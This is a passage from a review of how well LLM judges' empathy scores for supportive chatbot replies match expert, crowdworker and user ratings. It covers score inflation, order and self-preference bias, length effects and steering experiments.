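On average across all seven attributes, the experts and the judges agree on the top three chatbots and the worst one. They disagree about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the experts rank seventh of the nine chatbots and the judges rank fourth. All four judges rated it highly, so a preference for their own model family can't fully explain the disagreement.

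### Scores near the top of the scale

The judges' overall averages for their four highest-ranked chatbots range from 4.80 to 4.92. The experts' averages for the same four range from 4.18 to 4.76, a spread almost five times as wide. The judges' scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room to distinguish better chatbots from worse ones.

In one published example, a person describes constant negative thoughts and says they feel self-conscious and fat. The expert rated seven of the ten replies 3 for empathy, two 4, and only the reply from Qwen2.5 5. GPT-4o and Gemini gave all nine chatbot replies a 5, so their scores don't distinguish the expert's top choice from the other eight.

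Inflation therefore varies between chatbots. Subtracting a fixed amount would fully correct Claude's scores only if it overrated every chatbot equally, as in Badawi and colleagues' invented example, where Claude scores each one exactly 0.8 points too high. In the real data, Claude gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 4.98 for empathy and Llama 3.1's replies 4.96, while the experts gave them 4.60 and 4.36. Subtracting the same number from both of Claude's averages would leave the chatbots almost tied, although the experts saw a clear difference.

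On average, the judges gave higher scores than the experts in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute. This inflation was largest for empathy with three of the four judges. For guidance, which covers whether a reply offers clear next steps, inflation ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 points. Consistency was 0.85 to 0.95 and absolute agreement 0.48 to 0.84, so the judges did somewhat better on guidance than on empathy. That fits the earlier results on behaviour visible in the text, but the experts' scores for guidance were also lower, which left the judges more room on the scale.

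"Inflation" here means only that the judges scored higher than these experts. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the strictest and most generous psychiatrists were further apart on empathy than any judge was from the experts here. But the difference still matters to anyone who sets a minimum score. If a developer required an average of 4.5 for empathy, only GPT-4o would pass on the experts' scores. The judges' averages across all nine sources were between 4.57 and 4.78, so a typical source would pass on their scores.

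Score levels also depend on the criteria in the prompt. *CARE-MH* (2026) scores replies from one mental health benchmark using another benchmark's criteria, which makes it possible to compare systems originally tested on different scales.

### What the averages hide about single replies

Badawi and colleagues also publish error figures for about 8,900 single replies per judge. Claude's mean squared error for empathy was 1.181. Part of that is its average inflation of 0.641 points, which contributes its square:

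$$1.181 - 0.641^2 = 1.181 - 0.411 = 0.770$$

Even after subtracting the inflation, Claude's score for a reply typically differs from the expert's by about 0.88 points (the square root of 0.770) on a five-point scale.

The experts' empathy scores averaged 4.05 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so giving every reply a 4.05 without reading it would produce a typical error of 0.98 points. The typical error of Claude's corrected scores is only about a tenth smaller.

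The published standard deviations also imply a correlation of about 0.5 between each of the four judges and the expert on single replies. If the scores were normally distributed, each judge would put two randomly chosen replies in the same order as the expert about two times in three. This is better than chance, but much weaker agreement than a consistency of 0.91 suggests.

Some of this error may come from the experts' ratings. The experts took 5 to 10 minutes to review a conversation and its ten replies, or 4 to 9 seconds for each of the 70 ratings. Badawi and colleagues estimate the total at 80 to 170 hours, about enough to go through the 1,000 conversations once, so it seems that only one expert rated each reply. They don't report how well the experts agreed. If the experts agreed as poorly as the counselling experts and psychiatrists in the studies described earlier, even an excellent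 judge's scores would correlate weakly with a single expert's.

### Safety and relevance

The judges' consistency was much lower for safety (0.26 to 0.69) and relevance (0.31 to 0.73) than for empathy. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging these attributes may take specialist knowledge that the models lack.

Another reason seems to be that the chatbots' safety scores were so close. The experts thought nearly all the replies were safe, and every chatbot's average was between 4.46 and 4.96, so even small errors can change the ranking. For o4-mini, the residual mean square was lower for safety (0.018) than for empathy (0.025). But the mean square for differences between sources was only 0.031 for safety, compared with 0.407 for empathy, which is why the ICCs are so far apart.

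On single replies, the judges were only slightly worse at safety than at empathy. Their correlations with the experts, inferred from the error figures, were 0.36 to 0.52 for safety and 0.47 to 0.50 for empathy.

The experts' safety scores averaged 4.72 (standard deviation 0.73), while o4-mini's averaged 4.97 (standard deviation 0.32). The experts must therefore have given low scores to a fair number of replies that o4-mini rated perfectly safe. A team that relies on o4-mini to catch rare dangerous replies could miss some of them.

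CounselBench is a set of counselling questions with replies that experts rated on six clinical dimensions. LLM judges consistently overrated the models' replies and overlooked safety problems that the experts identified. The experts' main safety concern was unauthorised medical advice, which can appear in a reply that is otherwise kind and well written.

Researchers still use LLM judges on CounselBench questions. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score chatbots' answers to these questions and found that one kind of warmth training raised two models' scores but lowered a third's by 0.39 points. They attributed the inconsistency partly to using an LLM judge.

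### Choosing the better of two replies

A judge that only picks the better of two replies doesn't need to use a rating scale the way people do. *HEART* (2026), by researchers at the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three universities, tested this kind of judging with 300 unfinished conversations based on ESConv. People and language models each wrote the supporter's next message, in one to three sentences. Human raters chose the message that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. LLM judges also chose between the messages, but they were given a rubric with five qualities that the human raters didn't see.

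Over 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time (a kappa of roughly 0.57), and people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time (roughly 0.59).

The near-tie may overstate how well the judges do. *HEART* defines agreement between models and people as a match between the majority of the LLM judges and the majority of the human raters, with five people rating each pair. If the 79.5% is instead agreement between individual people, the two figures aren't comparable, because a majority is easier to match than one person. The size of the difference depends on how disagreement is distributed across the pairs. Another person would match the majority 79.5% of the time if all the disagreement came from a few pairs that were pure toss-ups, and about 87% of the time if it were spread evenly over all pairs.

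Agreement between models and people fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs. This is partly due to the definition, since *HEART* counts a pair as ambiguous if the human raters had no clear consensus and the LLM judges' rankings on the five qualities were mixed. When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm messages that could fit almost any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

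The LLM judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. They seem to share some preferences that people don't have.

In *HEART*, LLM judges showed no sign of favouring chatbots over people more than human raters did. The judges preferred the chatbot's message to the human one in 53.3% of comparisons. Human raters preferred it in 46.8% and called 17.4% a tie, so they chose the chatbot in 57% of comparisons when ties are excluded. The team's commercial interest makes the results less convincing, since *HEART*'s leaderboard ranks Hippocratic AI's own model second, just behind GPT-5.

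Other studies also find that judges agree less when the replies are similar. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), language models edited physicians' replies to make them more empathic, and two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, judged the results. The two judges agreed closely when they compared a physician's reply with a model's, but less when models had written both. Qwen3 rated more of those pairs as ties, and a human check confirmed that the tied replies were very similar.

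In the 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues, people agreed with the LLM judge more often as the gap in total scores grew, but none of the gaps on the six individual behaviours predicted agreement by itself. The total may therefore be a better guide to people's preferences than the score for any one behaviour.

### Perfect scores that people did not give

Judges don't inflate every chatbot's scores. *EmplifAI* tested models on short Japanese dialogues in which a supporter responds to someone with a chronic illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues from each model on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue on the same qualities. The table shows the average scores for general empathy and the correlation between Gemini's and the crowdworkers' scores across each model's 100 dialogues.

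| Model that wrote the dialogues | Gemini's average | Crowdworkers' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | undefined |
| DeepSeek (32 billion parameters) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini scored the best model almost a point higher than people did, and the two weakest models about 0.8 points lower. Subtracting the average inflation from every score would make the weaker models' scores even less accurate. Some of the low scores may be due to the study automatically giving the minimum to any dialogue in the wrong format.

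Among the top-rated chatbots, Gemini also scored o3-pro 0.75 points higher than DeepSeek on empathy, while the crowdworkers rated the two almost equally. On harmlessness, the crowdworkers slightly preferred DeepSeek.

Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues a 5 for empathy, so its scores can't be used to rank them, and their correlation with people's scores is undefined. On the four qualities where Gemini's scores for o3-pro varied, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16, and none was distinguishable from zero.

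The researchers read the dialogues where Gemini and the crowdworkers differed most. The o3-pro replies were polite and constructive, but some moved too quickly to solutions. In one case, the supporter pointed out the patient's mistake and said it was not too late to correct it. Gemini treated such replies as flawless, but the crowdworkers seemed to want the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress first.

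*EmplifAI* concludes that a judge should be more capable than the models it scores. The study can't establish this, because it used only one judge and only one model clearly stronger than that judge. The scale may have had too few points for Gemini to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. In MentalAlign-70k, judges gave very high scores even to much smaller chatbots, so a stronger judge might not solve the problem.

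### Conversations that become hostile

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on conversations in which a simulated user describes a morally troubling situation and grows steadily more hostile. GPT-4o scored five chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities. To check those scores, three trained graduate researchers rated 70 of the dialogues with the same instructions and rubric.

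The paper reports how well GPT-4o's scores correlated with the annotators' average, and how reliable that average was. As with the communication experts, the fair benchmark is a hypothetical fourth annotator. If $ICC_1$ is the reliability of one annotator and $ICC_3$ that of the average of three, that person should correlate with the average at about

$$r = \sqrt{ICC_1 \times ICC_3}$$

For empathy, $ICC_3$ is 0.72, which corresponds to an $ICC_1$ of 0.46, so $r$ is 0.58.

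| Quality | GPT-4o | Expected for a fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o did at least as well as another human annotator would on empathy and tone, and clearly worse on the other two. With 70 dialogues, the 95% interval around its correlation for empathy is about 0.5 to 0.8, so its small lead over a human annotator could be due to chance. The chatbots in the sample also varied widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

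The weak result for ethical guidance seems to be due to the judge, GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues attribute it to lower agreement among people, but their annotators were about as reliable on ethical guidance (0.69) as on respectful tone (0.68). A chatbot that sympathises with a user's excuses can sound caring while failing to object to what the user did, and GPT-4o was much better at scoring how caring a reply sounded than whether it objected.

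The team repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5. The five chatbots' overall averages were in the same order, but the levels differed. The weakest chatbot, Cosmo-3B, averaged 4.3 with GPT-4o as the judge and 3.4 with Gemini.

The result did depend on the judge in a closer comparison, between Llama 3 and Emotional-Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on empathetic and supportive conversations. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average empathy score for single replies rose from 6.47 to 6.81 after fine-tuning. With Gemini, it rose only from 6.12 to 6.14, and when Gemini scored whole dialogues, the fine-tuned version scored slightly lower than the original.

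## Experiments that change the reply and watch the score

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on supportive conversations raised its empathy score from GPT-4o but barely changed its score from Gemini. The scores don't show which features of the replies caused the difference, and high agreement with human raters wouldn't show it either. If the best replies in a sample are also the longest and warmest, a judge that rewards length will agree with human raters about as well as one that recognises understanding. Researchers can distinguish between these two kinds of judge by changing one feature of a reply, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the score changes.

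Few researchers have run such experiments on supportive dialogue, so for some features the best evidence comes from other tasks.

### Steering replies towards warmth or understanding

Activation steering changes a model's replies by altering its internal activity while it writes. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, ran 100 high-scoring and 100 zero-scoring EPITOME exchanges through a model and subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first. The resulting list of numbers, called a direction, points from less empathic exchanges towards more empathic ones. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activity during generation should make the reply more empathic. Jisun built an affective direction from the labels for emotional reactions and a cognitive one from the labels for interpretations. Three open models then answered 40 emotional and 10 neutral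 prompts with each direction applied at several strengths.

The affective direction raised the EPITOME classifier's score for emotional reactions by 0.29 for Qwen2.5, 0.11 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Gemma 2, on a scale from 0 to 2. Qwen2.5's gain is about a quarter of the normal gap between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The cognitive direction changed much of the text but did not change the interpretations score. Either the new replies showed no more understanding than the old ones, or the classifier couldn't detect the difference.

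Jisun tested GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, both scoring from 1 to 7, and the EPITOME classifier, retrained on the public Reddit data. The first check was whether each scored replies to emotional prompts higher than replies to neutral ones. For affective empathy, all three did, by at least 2.6 standard deviations. Krippendorff's alpha between the two LLM judges was 0.70 to 0.84. The results for cognitive empathy were much worse.

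| Cognitive empathy | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in GPT-4o's scores (standard deviations) | 2.65 | 2.68 | 3.25 |
| Gap in Moonshot's scores | −0.06 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Gap in the classifier's scores | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Alpha between the two LLM judges | 0.24 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

One possible reason is the wording of the scale, which ran from no understanding to deep understanding. A good answer to a factual question shows a deep understanding of the question, and Moonshot's model may have rated it higher for that. The high alphas for affective empathy may make the judges look better than they are, since it is easy to tell a sympathetic message from a factual answer.

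The second check used 617 Reddit replies that were not in the training data. The interpretations classifier was 82% accurate, but it never predicted the middle level, "weak". It scored 10 of the 23 weak interpretations as absent and the other 13 as strong. The emotional reactions classifier predicted all three levels and had a macro-F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for the interpretations classifier.

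For the third check, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and closing. In the middle, one reply named the person's particular experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier scored the specific reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, by an average of 0.12, which chance could explain. The classifier may still detect such differences, because a test with 16 pairs would find a true effect of the observed size only about 30% of the time. Jisun ran only the classifier on these pairs, so they provide no evidence about the LLM judges.

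Another test replaced the person's message with a placeholder and rescored the replies. The gap in affective scores between replies to emotional and neutral prompts hardly changed. The classifier therefore detects warmth mostly from the reply, as Sharma and colleagues' own test without the post had suggested.

The human panel couldn't settle what the instruments had left open, because it failed its own check. Six unpaid volunteers compared eight pairs of replies written to differ in warmth and eight written to differ in understanding. Excluding "same" answers, they chose the warmer reply 23 times out of 42 and the more understanding one 21 times out of 47, both close to chance. Jisun therefore draws no conclusion from the panel's views on the steered replies. The failure also casts some doubt on the 16 pairs in the third check, because readers might not have noticed the intended difference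 in those either.

Even the affective result is partly circular, because Jisun derived the direction from EPITOME labels and measured its effect with a classifier also trained on EPITOME labels. The steered replies may contain more emotional vocabulary without making anyone feel more supported.

### The same replies on two instruments

Ha and colleagues also used activation steering, and they compared the EPITOME classifiers with GPT-5-mini across all three components and three models. The table gives the average scores before steering, each over 200 replies, with the classifier first and GPT-5-mini second.

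| Component | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.86 / 1.67 | 1.14 / 1.69 | 1.03 / 1.60 |
| Interpretations | 0.46 / 1.88 | 0.16 / 1.78 | 0.24 / 1.75 |
| Explorations | 0.15 / 1.15 | 0.32 / 1.03 | 0.02 / 0.90 |

The classifier's scores differ from GPT-5-mini's throughout, but both change by similar amounts when warmth changes. Steering away from emotional reactions lowered the classifier's averages by 0.22 to 0.29 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.22 to 0.27. For interpretations, strong steering raised Mistral's average from 0.24 to 1.60 on the classifier, but only from 1.75 to 1.90 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's scores were already near the maximum, so the small increase doesn't show that it failed to detect an improvement.

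Without hand labels for these replies, we can't tell which set of scores is right. Both look odd next to the human labels on the Reddit corpus, where interpretations average 0.89. The classifier's scores imply that the three models show at most about half as much understanding as Reddit users, while GPT-5-mini's imply that nearly every reply contains a strong interpretation.

An experiment by Ha and colleagues gives reason to doubt the classifier. They told the models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask one open question. The classifier's average score for explorations rose from 0.12 to 1.22 for Llama, and by more for the other two models, but its averages for interpretations barely changed. It seems more likely that the classifier detected the questions and missed much of the understanding than that the models didn't follow half of the instruction.

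The classifier can also score replies too high. In one published example, a poster describes lying on the grass on the way home and recommends enjoying nature. Mistral's steered reply agrees, remarks that people often forget to take a break, and thanks the poster for sharing. The classifier scored this as a strong interpretation, though the reply contains almost nothing about the poster's own experience.

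Ha and colleagues note that their classifiers for interpretations and explorations behave as if the only scores were 0 and 2. The same pattern is visible in Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RE-LLM*, who used an EPITOME classifier to measure the empathy of a chatbot that takes spoken input. If scores can only be 0, 1 or 2, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of 1s is

$$q = m(2 - m) - s^2$$

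For explorations on one set of acted recordings, the mean score was 1.206 and the standard deviation 0.954, so only about 5% of replies scored 1. The paper reports a 139% improvement over a text-only model, a rise from about 0.50 to 1.21. Since nearly all the scores are 0 or 2, this mostly means that the share of replies scoring 2 rose from about a quarter to 58%. The chatbot probably asked more questions, but the classifier's scores can't show whether they were good.

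### A template that people like

Chatbot replies differ in measurable ways from the Reddit replies used to train the EPITOME classifier. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* divided replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and looked for common sequences of these tactics.

Most of the models' replies followed one template. It starts with an optional expression of emotion, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that", followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order. Advice and information come next, mixed with more paraphrasing, and longer replies then alternate between reassurance and advice. In the first study, where people labelled every tactic, the template matched 83% to 90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies by writers with a background in psychology. The researchers had developed the template on these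 replies, so they tested it again on newer models and different posts, where it matched 60% to 83% of model replies and 6% of highly rated Reddit comments.

Two of the three models wrote shorter replies than the human writers, averaging 147 and 166 words compared with 234, so length can't be the main reason that people rated the models' replies as more empathic. But the study can't show that the template caused the higher ratings, because it didn't add the template to any replies or remove it from any.

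The tactic counts may explain why the two instruments Ha and colleagues used disagree. Self-disclosure, which can earn a strong interpretation score, appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments in the second study and in none of the model replies in the first. A classifier trained on Reddit may therefore rely on a signal that chatbots almost never give. EPITOME also gives a 2 for paraphrasing the person's feelings or experiences, which at least 95% of the models' replies did in both studies. GPT-5-mini may therefore have given high average scores because it applied the rules literally.

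That still doesn't make them right. The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues scored "Being alone is difficult" as only a weak interpretation, and they might score a paraphrase that a chatbot includes in every reply the same way.

### Length and stock phrases

The best evidence on length in this literature is a by-product of Jisun's steering study. Removing the cognitive direction from Gemma's activity, instead of adding to it, shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66. It also lowered GPT-4o's cognitive empathy score by 0.40 on the seven-point scale, compared with removing random directions. GPT-4o gave about 0.67 points more for each extra hundred words. After Jisun adjusted for length and for differences between prompts, the drop shrank to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so without the adjustment a researcher could have mistaken shorter replies for less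 understanding ones.

The classifier's score also fell, by 0.20, and adjusting for length hardly changed this. But the classifier processes only the first 64 tokens of a reply, roughly 50 words. This limit prevents it from rewarding padding, but also excludes about half of a 100-word reply. In a reply that follows the template, the classifier would probably process the opening paraphrase and validation but not a question at the end.

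Jisun's estimate doesn't isolate length bias, because longer replies to the same prompt may also be better. A more direct test would be to pad a reply with sentences that add nothing and score it again.

Similarly, Shi and colleagues used the older warmth score from their comparison of judges to rate a few short replies written by hand.

| Reply | Warmth score |
|---|---|
| "Just OK." | 0.187 |
| "OK." | 0.153 |
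| "That sounds really tough." | 0.124 |
| The same, plus an apology for what the person is going through | 0.122 |
| The same again, plus an offer to listen | 0.091 |

Each added expression of sympathy lowered the score. A handful of made-up replies was enough to reveal this serious fault, which a correlation with human ratings might not have explained.

Length may also have helped the prompted judges on the easy pairs in that comparison, because those pairs contrasted an empathetic answer with a short neutral one. A judge that always chose the longer answer might have done nearly as well.

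Stock phrases are harder to study because they are often appropriate. LLM judges favoured generic warm messages in *HEART*, but the study didn't add or remove such phrases to test their effect. One of Jisun's examples shows that these phrases may not need to fit the conversation closely. GPT-4o gave nearly identical ratings to two replies to someone whose sibling had stopped speaking to them. One began "I'm so sorry to hear that you're going through this", and the other began "I can sense the pain in your voice", although the person's message was written.

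### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two replies, the researcher can swap their order and check whether the judge picks the same reply again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs of summaries and four judges that had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent judge, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

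Judges differ in how strongly they favour an answer because of its position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 general questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance.

Even a more capable judge can change its answer when the order of the options changes. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning paper and a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses.

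These tasks are quite different from judging empathy, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality, as chatbots' supportive replies often are.

The usual precaution is to ask the judge to compare the replies in both orders. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) did this with 1,000 queries when it compared its system with an older one on 500 conversations. It counted a win only if the judge chose the same system both times, and counted any disagreement as a tie. This prevents a preference for one position from giving either system a win, but it also hides how often the judge's choice changed with the order. With a judge as inconsistent as DeepSeek-V3.1 was on summaries, more than half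 of the comparisons would become ties, so the reversal rate is worth publishing too.

### A judge's own replies

A judge might also favour text written by its own model. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each write 156 short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. Both models then rated all 312 speeches from 1 to 3. The table gives the average scores for affective empathy.

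| Writer | GPT-4o as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.679 | 2.340 |
| Claude | 2.346 | 2.083 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o inflates its own scores and Claude deflates its own. There is a simpler explanation. Both judges gave GPT-4o's speeches higher scores, and GPT-4o gave higher scores than Claude to both writers. Self-preference is whatever remains after allowing for these two differences:

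$$(2.679 - 2.346) - (2.340 - 2.083) = 0.333 - 0.257 = 0.076$$

If both judges favour their own replies equally, each scores them only about 0.04 points higher. A rough 95% interval for the 0.076, based on the published variances and correlations, runs from −0.05 to 0.20, so there may be no self-preference.

The paper calls the bias in cognitive empathy scores minimal, but those scores look slightly more like self-preference. GPT-4o rated its own speeches 0.032 points above Claude's, and Claude rated its own 0.109 points above GPT-4o's. The same calculation gives 0.141, which is still small on a scale from 1 to 3.

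Four members of the team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o's scores for these speeches were significantly higher than theirs, while Claude's were not. This could be self-preference or a general tendency to give high scores, since GPT-4o also scored Claude's speeches higher than Claude did. Human ratings of Claude's speeches would help distinguish these explanations.

### Who the patient is

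The speeches addressed patients of different ages, sexes, regions and levels of education, and the judges could see these details. Both judges gave Claude's speeches lower affective scores when the patient had a medical degree than when the patient had at most a high school diploma. The gap was 0.50 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.46 with Claude. The similar gaps suggest that Claude actually wrote less warmly to patients with medical training.

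GPT-4o scored Claude's speeches to the youngest and oldest patients 0.26 points higher than those to patients in between, while Claude scored them only 0.03 points higher. Both judges rated the same speeches, so the text alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4o may have responded to the patient's stated age, or to something in the wording that had less effect on Claude's scores. Age was also correlated with diagnosis, because all the children had obesity and all the patients with Alzheimer's disease were at least 70.

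Neither judge's scores differed significantly by sex or region. But the human raters found GPT-4o's speeches to African women less warm than those to European women, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the judges failed to detect this. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because there were only ten speeches per group and both judges' scores differed in the same direction as the human ones.

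Ha and colleagues also varied identity by telling the chatbot to be, for example, a cynical person, an engineer or a Black person. These instructions changed the replies, so a change in the score could come from the chatbot or from the classifier.

A researcher could test a judge for identity bias by keeping the reply the same and changing only the description of the person who wrote or received it. Some differences in score might be justified, since a good reply to a child may be a poor one to a doctor. The cleanest test would use a short reply that suits anyone, such as "This must be terrifying", because its score should stay the same.

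## Judges' scores and what people in the conversation report

Nearly all the reference labels so far came from people who read the conversation afterwards. When researchers have asked the people seeking support, their answers have usually agreed poorly with scores from outside judges, whether human or model.

### Recipients, crowdworkers and experts

The Perceived Empathy data that Kumar and colleagues used includes ratings from the people who received the replies, but only for six of the nine questions, the ones about how the reply made the person feel. On these questions, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than experts did (median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11), although experts are the usual benchmark for LLM judges.

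The paper gives no kappa between Gemini and the recipients. On the same six questions, Gemini's median kappa was 0.60 with the experts and about 0.10 with the crowd, so its agreement with the recipients was probably low too.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers' lead may be artificial. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers were generous too. Two generous groups can get a higher kappa without agreeing any better about which replies are good. With quadratic weights,

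$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + d^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two sets of ratings, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations, and $d$ is the gap between their averages. Suppose crowdworkers and experts both correlate with recipients at 0.33, and every group's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the crowdworkers' average equals the recipients', their kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is 2.4 points lower, theirs is 0.11. Inflation alone could therefore produce the published result, though only with a large gap in averages. Correlations would help to settle the matter, but the paper reports only kappas for this comparison.

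The other possibility is that the experts were measuring something recipients don't care about. They judge how skilfully a reply follows the principles of good support. In their later study of people practising with a language model, Kumar and colleagues suggest that noticing an intention to comfort may be enough to make someone feel heard. If crowdworkers also reward good intentions, their agreement with recipients would reflect something that matters to recipients.

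Recipients also respond to things outside the text. The later study cites evidence that people feel less heard by a reply they believe came from AI than by a comparable one they believe a person wrote. A judge that reads only the text can't detect that difference.

A fine-tuned classifier's scores also differed greatly from recipients' reports. *Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 text sessions between trainees on a peer-support site. One trainee brought a real problem and the other helped, using techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In 85 sessions the person seeking support reported feeling "heard and understood", but the EPITOME classifier's average score was 1.69 out of 6.

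Those two figures are hard to compare. A message scores 6 only if it contains a strong emotional reaction, a strong interpretation and a strong exploration, and few messages in an hour-long chat need all three. The trainees were also giving feedback to a fellow trainee, which may have made them kinder. The complaints are more informative. Some people said the helper had asked too many questions or kept repeating what they had already discussed. EPITOME gives credit for questions and paraphrases but has no penalty for overusing them.

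### Users rating their own conversations

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from users during fairly ordinary use. Employees of a large technology company used a chatbot for their own tasks and problems over about four weeks, and 109 completed at least five conversations each, for a total of 695. About 44% of the conversations were about information tasks such as writing, 30% about personal issues and 26% about work issues. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-4 with a prompt encouraging empathy, Llama 2, or GPT-3.5 with an extra step that tracked the user's intentions.

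After each conversation, users rated every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) overall and on seven dimensions: understanding of the user's feelings, perspective and circumstances; appropriateness; concern; curiosity; and memory of earlier exchanges. Users could mark empathy as not applicable, and they considered it relevant to only 46% of replies. A judge that has to score every reply will therefore score many for which users did not consider empathy relevant.

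A single bad reply seemed to lower a conversation's overall score substantially. Conversations with at least one "poor" or "very poor" rating scored 0.66 points lower, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. Some of this difference may reflect other weaknesses in the same conversations, since the study didn't insert bad replies experimentally. Averaging a judge's scores for individual replies would largely hide one bad reply. In a conversation with ten replies, the average number in the study, lowering one reply's score from 4 to 2 reduces the mean by only 0.2. The length of the chatbot's replies had no significant effect on users' ratings.

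Users also differed in how they rated. The measured factors, including the chatbot, the user's traits and whether there was a poor reply, explained 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Allowing for stable differences between individuals raised this to 50%, so about a fifth of the variation came from differences between users that their age, gender, attitudes to AI and self-reported empathy didn't explain.

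The comments show why a judge may need more than the transcript. One user typed "simple steps to adopt" and got advice about adopting a child, when they wanted to adopt leadership skills. The same user marked replies down for not including videos they had never asked for. Another described guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister. The chatbot said it was really sorry to hear that but could not help, and recommended talking to a professional. The user called this "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'", though an EPITOME rater could reasonably credit the apology as an emotional reaction.

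Users ranked understanding their perspective as the most important dimension, ahead of responding appropriately and understanding their feelings. One said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful", a failure that a judge that scores only warmth would miss.

### How well a model predicts users' ratings

Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 672 whole conversations, along with definitions of the seven dimensions and the five-point scale, and asked it to predict the average of the user's ratings for each one. Over ten runs, the rank correlation averaged 0.369, so the predictions partly tracked the users' ratings, but the other results are less encouraging.

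| Measure | GPT-4o | Always "very good" | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48.7% | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Within one level | 96.0% | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.272 | 0.127 | 0.121 |

The last two columns follow from the published label counts. Users' averages rounded to "good" or "very good" in 604 conversations and to "poor" or "very poor" in 20. Suh and colleagues describe the 96% within one level as strong, but always answering "good" would do slightly better. GPT-4o's macro-F1, though low, shows that it did more than repeat a common label.

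Personal differences in rating style can't explain all of this. If they account for about a fifth of the variation, as in the overall ratings, a judge that predicted everything else perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.89. The rest of the shortfall could come from careless ratings, GPT-4o's own mistakes, or expectations that users never typed, which no model has access to. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

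A judge could also be trained directly on users' ratings. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, used the same conversations to train scoring models. One was trained only on users' ratings. Others, for particular kinds of task, were also trained to prefer rewrites that followed patterns of empathy designed by two of the authors. A separate GPT-4o judge scored how well replies matched those patterns. The team used these tools and reported that its new chatbots closed 73% of the gap between desired and perceived empathy. That figure depends on the scoring models' estimates of perceived empathy, so it needs to be confirmed with people who use the new chatbots.

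### A coaching trial with outcomes

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, compared an LLM judge's scores with users' reports and with changes in behaviour. They built three WhatsApp chatbots on GPT-4o to coach people to be more active. They told the first not to be empathetic, let the second keep GPT-4o's usual style, and gave the third extra instructions based on how health professionals respond to cues such as self-criticism. Over six weeks, each participant was due to use each version for two separate weeks. The trial began with 33 people, but the main analysis covers only 13.

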